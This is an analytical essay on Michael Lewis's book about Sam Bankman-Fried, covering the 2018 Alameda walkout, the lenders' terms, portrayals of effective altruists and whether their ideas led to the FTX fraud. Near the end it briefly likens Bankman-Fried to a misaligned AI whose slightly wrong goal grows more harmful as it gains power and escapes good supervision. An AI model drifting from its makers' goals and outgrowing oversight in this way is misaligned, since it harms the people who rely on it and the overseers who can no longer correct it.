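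### The walkout

The lenders lost patience first, and on 22 March 2018 Ding told Bankman-Fried at the Berkeley office that he and Tallinn were calling in most of their money. Alameda could not pay all the interest it owed, so it returned about 80 per cent of the loans and negotiated a lower rate on the rest. Tallinn later told Semafor that he had never heard of any mismanagement and had recalled his loan mainly because Bankman-Fried seemed to have found other financing.

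In early April, four executives called Bankman-Fried into a conference room. In their planning document for the meeting, which TIME's reporters read, they accused him of "gross negligence", misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor performance. They did not trust him to meet investors alone. "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain," they wrote. They offered to buy him out if he resigned as chief executive and threatened to leave if he refused. Two people who were there told TIME he sat in silence and then walked out. The next day he told them he was staying.

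The offer was $1 million, according to Fox Business, which cited Bankman-Fried's own papers. Lewis writes that this was a fraction of what Bankman-Fried thought the firm was worth, and that the small print would have made him liable for the tax on all Alameda's future profits. Lewis also writes that some of the managers hoped to bankrupt him so that he could never trade again. Much of this part of the story comes from Nishad Singh, who stayed. Singh said the managers wanted severance even though they were resigning, and that they claimed to be worth more than 100 per cent of the company because Bankman-Fried was a "net negative".

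That claim is less absurd than Singh makes it sound. If Alameda was worth $10 million with Bankman-Fried and would have been worth $15 million without him, the others had contributed 150 per cent of its actual value. But Bankman-Fried could not pay them on that basis, because their share would have been more than the firm was worth.

On 9 April the management team and about half the employees left, with between $1 million and $2 million in severance. Mac Aulay, an Australian whose visa depended on her job, had to leave the country soon afterwards. She told Lewis that there had been "one hundred small things" but no smoking gun.

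### What happened next

With nobody left to stop him, Bankman-Fried turned Modelbot on. "We turned it on and it instantly started making us lots of money," Singh told Lewis. Then the missing XRP turned up. Alameda had mislabelled its transfers, so the coins had been piling up at an exchange that did not know whose they were. The people who had stayed concluded that Bankman-Fried had been right all along. Readers can easily agree with them, because Lewis describes the managers' fears before these two pieces of good news.

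The order of events is only weak evidence that the critics were wrong. If Modelbot had a one in five chance of ruining the firm, it would still have made money four times out of five, and its critics would have looked foolish each time. Alameda did recover the XRP, but Semafor reports that it misplaced about $10 million of coins in all, and that they had lost at least $3 million of their value by the time it got them back. Bankman-Fried correctly predicted that the coins would turn up, but the lenders would still have wanted to know that they were missing.

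Bankman-Fried's papers also suggest that Alameda had changed by the time Modelbot succeeded. According to Fox Business, he wrote that the firm had dealt with the problems in March and built better systems for calculating its profits, losses and transfers, and that these had led to more profitable trading. If that is right, Modelbot did well partly because Alameda had adopted some of what the managers had been asking for. In Lewis's version, the bot starts making money as soon as they leave, and he gives them no credit for it.

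Some later retellings go too far in the other direction. A reader in the discussion of *Understanding FTX's crimes* quotes the columnist Matt Levine's version, in which the managers wanted to tell investors that $4 million was missing, Bankman-Fried wanted to say it was still there, and the managers quit in horror. West disputes this because he checked the agenda for the buyout meeting and found nothing about hiding the loss from investors. He does not rule out that somebody cared about this, but he thinks it is misleading to call it the central concern.

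West had no reason to flatter Bankman-Fried. He had left a company he founded to join Alameda, and he largely blamed Bankman-Fried for its failure. He remembers Bankman-Fried as a bad chief executive who never prepared for their meetings and played video games during them, and he recalls that the firm made less money in his time there than it would have by buying and holding bitcoin. But he also recalls that Bankman-Fried let him tell job applicants why they should not join, and that his severance agreement left him free to criticise the firm. One of TIME's anonymous sources says that Bankman-Fried threatened to destroy people who challenged him. Bankman-Fried may have treated the two of them differently. The planning document is stronger evidence than either man's memory, because the managers wrote it before they knew how things would turn out. In it, they accuse him of keeping bad results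 from investors, which would cover the XRP even if nobody listed it separately.

### The "shark loan"

The lenders also shocked Singh. Lewis, following him, writes that effective altruists were more ruthless with each other than Russian oligarchs, and that Alameda's investors charged 50 per cent interest on what Singh called a "shark loan". Heicklen objects in Asterisk that Alameda's backers accepted less than hedge fund investors usually get, which is about 80 per cent of the profits, while the managers take 20 per cent and an annual fee of 2 per cent of the assets.

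Her comparison equates 50 per cent interest with a 50 per cent share of the profits, but the amounts can be very different. If a firm takes $100 million for a year and doubles it, lenders at 50 per cent get $50 million in interest, while hedge fund investors get $80 million of the profit, ignoring the 2 per cent fee. If the firm makes only $30 million, the investors get $24 million, but the firm still owes lenders $50 million in interest and has to find $20 million elsewhere. If it loses $20 million, the investors bear the loss, while the firm owes its lenders $150 million and has only $80 million. The loan is cheaper for the firm only when it makes more than 62.5 per cent.

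Heicklen grants that the comparison is imperfect, because interest is due even in a bad year, and that nobody can make it properly without knowing the loan terms. Having to pay interest regardless hurts in a month like February 2018. Still, the rate was not obviously greedy. A lender can lose everything if a crypto firm fails and gets only the agreed interest if it thrives, and Mowshowitz thinks 50 per cent was, if anything, a bit low. TIME's sources say that Alameda could never have raised so much money on such favourable terms outside the movement.

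In Lewis's figures for the whole of 2018, the investors' return looks more like a share of the profits than a flat 50 per cent on their capital. Alameda made $30 million trading with $40 million, and the investors took half the profit, or $15 million. A flat 50 per cent on the capital would have given them $20 million, and the usual hedge fund split $24 million. Alameda spent $5 million on payroll and severance and another $5 million on other expenses. That left $5 million before tax, from which the firm gave $1.5 million to effective altruist causes.

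Only 5 per cent of the $30 million reached charity. Mowshowitz points out that the $30 million was not really profit, because the firm had to pay its staff and bills out of it. The donations were 30 per cent of the $5 million that was left, still short of the half that the founders had planned to give. Bankman-Fried had left Jane Street thinking that he could make $1 million a day, but his new firm gave away only $1.5 million that year.

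Singh says the departing managers told investors that Bankman-Fried was only pretending to be an effective altruist. The donation, though small, counts against this accusation, because Alameda was short of cash and could have used the money to borrow less at very high rates. Mowshowitz thinks Bankman-Fried lied constantly, but he takes the donation as a sign that the effective altruism was sincere.

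### What Bankman-Fried made of it

After FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried told the Wall Street Journal that people had left Alameda because of personal disputes and their own lack of productivity, and that the firm had fixed the problems they raised. In 2018 he had been harder on himself, writing that "no one was ultimately making sure that our trading and accounting were OK" and admitting that colleagues had worried at the time about many of the sloppy trades. He also called himself unempathetic and curt, and said the firm had become happier and more productive once he changed.

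In May 2018 Bankman-Fried made a spreadsheet of the damage. Semafor reports that he put a dollar value on the "grief effect" on each employee and on what the movement had lost when people left their previous jobs for Alameda, and concluded that the firm's net impact on the world had been "close to neutral". In a passage that Lewis quotes, he judged himself more severely, writing, "I did damage to the EA community." He thought he had made its members slightly more hostile to one another and slightly less trusting, and had probably done the world more harm than good so far.

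Bankman-Fried did not think of this as guilt in the usual sense. In the same period he wrote that fault is "just a construct of human society", and that he cared most about what people's actions showed about how they would probably behave in future. The managers had judged him the same way when they stopped trusting him after the night he left Modelbot running. He judged them that way too, and decided to hire fewer effective altruists.

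Heicklen argues in Asterisk that the people who saw most clearly what was wrong left in the walkout, so those who helped Bankman-Fried rebuild were more trusting, more comfortable with dubious practices or less well informed. Wang, Singh and Ellison, all effective altruists, stayed.

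## What does the book say effective altruists are like, and is it fair?

Lewis often writes "the effective altruists" when he means only Bankman-Fried and the three who stayed with him after the walkout, Ellison, Singh and Wang. The shorthand is natural, since they had met through the movement, but it makes it hard to tell whether he is describing one household in the Bahamas or everyone who shares its beliefs. Effective altruists with more ordinary lives hardly appear in the book. MacAskill told Harris that more than 9,000 people had pledged at least a tenth of their income to highly effective charities, and that they generally led normal middle-class lives.

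### Calculation and feeling

Lewis begins with MacAskill's account of the recruits. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, MacAskill told Lewis that three out of four people who sought him out on his university tours were young men with a background in maths or science. He said the movement appealed to "the demographics of a physics Ph.D. program", with ten times the average level of autism. But he was describing students at elite universities who had liked a talk about counting the lives they could save, and people who joined in other ways may be different. In 2024 he told Harris that the vast majority of effective altruists were pretty normal and that outsiders got their impression from the loudest ones on the internet, though by then he had more reason to make them sound normal.

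Lewis also makes a bigger claim, that ordinary feeling did not matter in the movement. He thinks "a cool lust for the most logical way to lead a good life" drove it. His main source is George Lerner, a psychiatrist who was treating about twenty effective altruists when he moved to the Bahamas to join FTX's staff. Lerner said that being an effective altruist had two parts, a focus on consequences and personal sacrifice. "It doesn't really start with people," he told Lewis. "It starts with suffering." His patients complained that their emotions got in the way when they tried to reduce decisions to numbers. Many had chosen not to have children because a child would take time from their work to help the world, though they might reconsider if they could persuade themselves that a child would make them happier and so more productive.

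Lerner knew these people well, but they were an unusual group, because many were relatives, friends or employees of Sam Bankman-Fried. His brother Gabe came to Lerner first, then Ellison and others from Alameda, and later Bankman-Fried himself. At least one of Lerner's generalisations seems wrong outside that circle. He said everyone in the Bahamas complained about the lack of people to date except the effective altruists, who didn't care. Mowshowitz, who knows many effective altruists, says they certainly do complain about it.

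The people in Lewis's own story also show plenty of emotion. Ellison called her mother in tears a couple of weeks after joining Alameda, and the managers who left were furious. MacAskill told Harris that after FTX collapsed he lost his moral motivation for a time and thought about giving up on effective altruism. His reasons were emotional rather than practical, and he felt as though someone had punched or stabbed him.

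Lewis has better evidence in the story of Carrick Flynn, an expert on pandemic prevention who ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022 with Bankman-Fried's money behind him. Flynn was terrified of public speaking and took criticism badly. He asked fellow effective altruists whether he should run, and none of them could see a good reason not to. Voters grew to resent the flood of advertising, Flynn walked out in the middle of a debate when the other candidates attacked him, and he lost. To estimate his chances, his advisers needed to consider how he and the voters would feel, which they could have guessed. They misjudged his chances because they left those feelings out.

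Mowshowitz is often harsher than Lewis about effective altruists, but he defends them here. He thinks ordinary philanthropy achieves little because donors give to whatever moves them, and that effective altruists at least try to find out what works. One effective altruist who summarised the book for others in the movement found Lewis condescending, as if he were describing clever children who trusted neither emotions nor adults. The same reviewer was glad that Lewis thought them sincere. Another thought Lewis made them look hypocritical, overconfident and a bit like a cult. A third found the portrait warmer than many newspaper articles about the movement's charity work.

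### Longtermism and AI

Lewis is most scornful about longtermism, the view that improving the far future, for example by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority. The argument for it depends on how many people could live in the future. Suppose 8 trillion people will be born if humanity survives, a thousand times as many as are alive now, and a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in 10,000. In expectation, the project saves 800 million future lives, and few projects could do as much good for people alive today.

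Lewis writes that the movement "turned its back on living people without bloodshed". He marvels that people who had given up money and fame for poor children in Africa did not rebel when they were asked to help "future children in another galaxy" instead. He takes their calm as more proof that they were following the maths.

But in the same example, the project also saves an expected 800,000 people living today. At $2,000 a life, the price in MacAskill's early pitch, saving that many through ordinary charity would cost $1.6 billion. A donor who cared nothing about future generations would still choose the project if it cost less than that. The one-in-10,000 figure is the weak point of this argument, because nobody can measure so small a change in the risk of extinction. Mowshowitz makes the same objection about present lives without the numbers. He worries about AI and pandemics because they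 could kill people now living, and he wants everyone to have grandchildren.

MacAskill has moved in the same direction. In *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022, he defended only a weak form of longtermism, in which the far future is one moral priority among several. He suggested that rich countries spend at least 1 per cent of their resources on it. Other effective altruists told him he had placed the danger from AI too far in the future. By 2024 he agreed, and told Harris that the risk to the 8 billion people alive today was reason enough to act.

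So Lewis is wrong about why many effective altruists changed causes, and people in the movement still give to the poor. His description fits the FTX foundation much better. In 2022 Bankman-Fried and his colleagues spent two nights in a penthouse discussing how to protect humanity from pandemics and AI. The foundation had given away $30 million in 2021 and expected to give $300 million in 2022 and $1 billion in 2023. Its staff had offered about a hundred experts $1 million each to give away as they thought best, rather than judging every application themselves. Bankman-Fried said that wasting a quarter of the money would be sad, but worth it if the rest became three times as effective. The foundation would then do 2.25 times as much good. Mowshowitz liked the idea but objected that bad grants can do harm as well as waste money, for instance by attracting people who only pretend to do the work.

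AI first comes up in the preface, where Lewis explains that Bankman-Fried needed "infinity dollars" to deal with the biggest dangers to life on earth, including nuclear war, pandemics and an AI that turned on mankind. It comes up again when Bankman-Fried invests $500 million in Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, apparently without consulting anyone. A colleague complained that they knew nothing about the company. John Ray, who ran FTX in bankruptcy, told Lewis that Anthropic was "just a bunch of people with an idea" and guessed that Bankman-Fried had been buying friends. Mowshowitz thinks the investment was obviously good financially and mattered more than everything else Bankman-Fried did for effective altruism put together, but he can't say whether it made a catastrophe more or less likely.

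### What the movement's leaders heard

One effective altruist found the 2018 walkout the most damaging part of the book. Lewis mostly takes Bankman-Fried's side, but even from Lewis's account, this reader found it hard to believe that the movement's leaders had not reacted more strongly.

According to TIME, Mac Aulay and others warned three of those leaders before and after the walkout: MacAskill; Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy; and Nick Beckstead, who later ran Bankman-Fried's foundation. TIME's sources say Mac Aulay complained about Bankman-Fried's honesty, his sole ownership of Alameda and his relationships with subordinates. At least three people cautioned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019. In emails that TIME's reporters read, one person wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". Bankman-Fried left CEA's board in 2019, but MacAskill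 kept supporting him. When Elon Musk asked in 2022 whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" That year Bankman-Fried's foundation gave about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill.

Bouscal told TIME that MacAskill had taken Bankman-Fried's side and "basically threatened" Mac Aulay on the phone. Bouscal, a close friend of Mac Aulay's, was with her at the time but not on the call. MacAskill later contacted Mac Aulay. By his account, the call had been heated, but she did not think he had meant to intimidate her. He remembers it being about something else.

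In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) answers the wider charge. He says he heard about the dispute only afterwards and did not know who was right. People described Bankman-Fried to him as reckless, uninterested in management and unwilling to settle for a lower return. But the investor he trusted most kept some money in Alameda and saw no need to remove Bankman-Fried from CEA's board. The people who left had predicted that Alameda would fail, so when it and FTX seemed to succeed, MacAskill concluded that they had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured. Several of the critics seemed to agree, and one former employee had "conceded epistemic defeat". During 2022, former employees, investors and advisers who had fallen out with Bankman-Fried advised his foundation, took its grants or traded on FTX, and some kept much of their savings there. MacAskill says several people who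 had left Alameda or cut their investment read his account and told him it was accurate.

A commenter on his post noticed that the complaints he remembered hearing were all about competence, whereas TIME's sources say they told him about dishonesty. The difference matters because a business's success is good evidence against a prediction that it will fail, but much weaker evidence that its owner has stopped lying, since a liar can also make money. Another commenter objected that the critics who returned had a financial reason to do so, because FTX had the money. That weakens their grants as evidence of trust, but people who left their own savings on the exchange must have thought the money was safe.

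It would be unfair to blame MacAskill for failing to predict the theft. None of TIME's sources foresaw it, and in March 2022 forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that FTX would default on any customers that year at 1.3 per cent. One person in the discussion of MacAskill's post had estimated in November 2021 that there was a 10 per cent annual chance that customers would lose money, but was thinking of hacks and bad investments. But MacAskill only had to decide whether to recommend Bankman-Fried to other people, and the warnings about Bankman-Fried's honesty were directly relevant to that decision.

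Lewis seems to leave most of this out. He reports that the departing managers attacked Bankman-Fried's reputation, especially with investors. But neither the effective altruist who summarised the book nor Mowshowitz, in a very long review, finds anything in it about warnings to MacAskill, Beckstead or Karnofsky. TIME had published its investigation more than six months before the book came out. The omission is kind to the leaders, but it is unfair to the people who warned them. Lewis portrays effective altruists as too innocent to see through Bankman-Fried, but about half of those at Alameda left within months, and some of them told the leaders why.

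### Was Bankman-Fried sincere?

Lewis believes that Bankman-Fried and his three colleagues really did want to make money in order to give it away. Mowshowitz agrees. He reasons that a complete fake would also have eaten vegan food and driven a Toyota Corolla, as Bankman-Fried did, so those habits prove nothing. But a fake would have given away just enough to convince people and kept the rest to protect his business, whereas Bankman-Fried gave away more than he needed to for show, and well before he could afford it, beginning with the $1.5 million in 2018.

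Harris was less impressed by the giving, pointing out that $100 million from a man with $30 billion is like $100,000 from a man with $30 million. MacAskill answered that nearly all of Bankman-Fried's wealth was in FTX shares, which he could not easily sell, and that critics had accused the foundation of growing too fast. A more serious problem is that, according to prosecutors, some of the donations came out of customers' money. If so, giving it away was no great sacrifice for him. Still, the donations show what Bankman-Fried wanted to do with some of the money, since he could have spent it on himself. He lived in a $30 million penthouse, but he shared it with nine other people.

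The main evidence on the other side comes from messages Bankman-Fried exchanged with Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist, in November 2022, days after FTX failed. Piper said he had been good at talking about ethics for someone who saw it as a game with winners and losers. He replied that he had to be, because "it's what reputations are made of, to some extent", and mentioned a "dumb game we woke westerners play". TheBlaze, a conservative American news site, presented this as a confession that his virtue had been a front.

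Bankman-Fried had good reason to say whatever might help him. *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF*, a post on the EA Forum, accuses him of lying for publicity in earlier interviews and suggests that he was still doing so in Piper's. Molly White, in *Everything Sam Bankman-Fried is doing*, argued that he was giving interviews only to stay out of jail. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the geometry of conscience*, asked why anyone so cynical would be open about it.

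Lewis later called the Vox interview an aberration. That is hard to accept, because Bankman-Fried had written much the same about himself in private. In a list of reasons why he and Ellison should not date, he told her there was a decent argument that his empathy and feelings were fake. MacAskill told Harris that the Vox messages were about the charitable gifts companies make for publicity. Mowshowitz takes them more literally. He thinks Bankman-Fried was admitting that he cared nothing for ordinary ethics and valued his reputation only because it was useful. One would expect that of a utilitarian who, as Ellison testified, rejected rules against lying and stealing. This reading fits the private note best, and it implies that Bankman-Fried sincerely held his own moral views even though he had contempt for other people's.

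### Did the ideas lead to the fraud?

Mowshowitz blames MacAskill for giving an aimless young utilitarian a number to maximise without limit, and for telling him to do it by making money, which is useful for almost any goal.

Mowshowitz compares Bankman-Fried to a misaligned AI, a system whose goal differs slightly from what its makers wanted. The difference may do little harm while the system is weak or well supervised, but it does more as the system becomes powerful and meets situations its makers did not plan for. At Jane Street, Bankman-Fried had good supervisors and got ahead by being honest and managing risk. In crypto, fraud was common, and every time he got away with something, he respected the rules less. Mowshowitz accepts that MacAskill did not foresee any of this and would not have approved of it.

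Soon after the collapse, MacAskill (2022) wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that he had thought people were unlikely to misuse effective altruist ideas in harmful ways, and that he had probably been wrong. He told Harris that he had feared someone would find a spreadsheet weighing the pros and cons of the fraud. The evidence that came out around the trial changed his mind, and he now thinks the fraud happened "in spite of" effective altruism.

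MacAskill mainly argues that the fraud made no sense even for someone who cared only about expected dollars. Alameda put about $5.5 billion into its hard-to-sell private investments. If it expected a 50 per cent return, it stood to gain $2.75 billion. FTX was worth $40 billion at the end of 2021, so a 7 per cent chance of destroying it would have cancelled that gain, even before counting any harm to customers or the movement. The people in charge also weren't calculating carefully. In June 2022 they thought Alameda owed FTX $16 billion, then found that a software bug had doubled the figure. MacAskill blames hubris, and cites the Harvard professor Eugene Soltes, who interviewed many white-collar criminals and found that they seldom weigh costs against benefits. For example, one business leader passed on secrets from a board meeting 23 seconds after it ended.

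But MacAskill also thinks that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues did not believe FTX was at serious risk. If they put the chance of ruin at 1 per cent rather than 7, the investments would have looked like a good bet. They could have been trying to maximise expected value and got the odds wrong, partly through hubris. MacAskill's example also has little bearing on June 2022, when Alameda's lenders wanted their money back. By then, refusing to use customers' deposits might have meant losing Alameda at once. A gambler who gave no weight to his promises could easily prefer to take the deposits and hope that Alameda recovered.

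MacAskill is more convincing when he says longtermism was not to blame. A donor who buys mosquito nets can reasonably take big financial risks, because the billionth dollar buys almost as many nets as the first. Longtermist causes have fewer good ways to spend money, so a second billion does less good than the first and is less worth gambling for.

A commenter on *Personal reflections on FTX* argues that effective altruists have committed more than a tenth of the largest financial frauds in history, although they make up about a millionth of the world's population. That comparison seems to depend mostly on FTX, and a single case can't show how likely effective altruists are to commit fraud. Ellison's testimony is better evidence that effective altruist ideas played some part, because she described how Bankman-Fried justified breaking rules. But she described his own strict utilitarianism,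 and most effective altruist leaders had argued against using utilitarianism to justify breaking rules. Years before FTX, someone in an online discussion group shared an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky arguing that for human beings the ends do not justify the means. Bankman-Fried asked why anyone would share it, since everybody already knew that.

MacAskill admits he used to treat such warnings as an afterthought when he explained effective altruism, and says he will now make respect for ordinary moral rules part of the main message. Mowshowitz doubts this will be enough. He regards the rules as patches on a theory whose goal is still to maximise good, and expects the cleverest recruits to notice this. One reader replied that effective altruists need no patch if they start from ordinary morality and use whatever time and money it leaves them to do more good.
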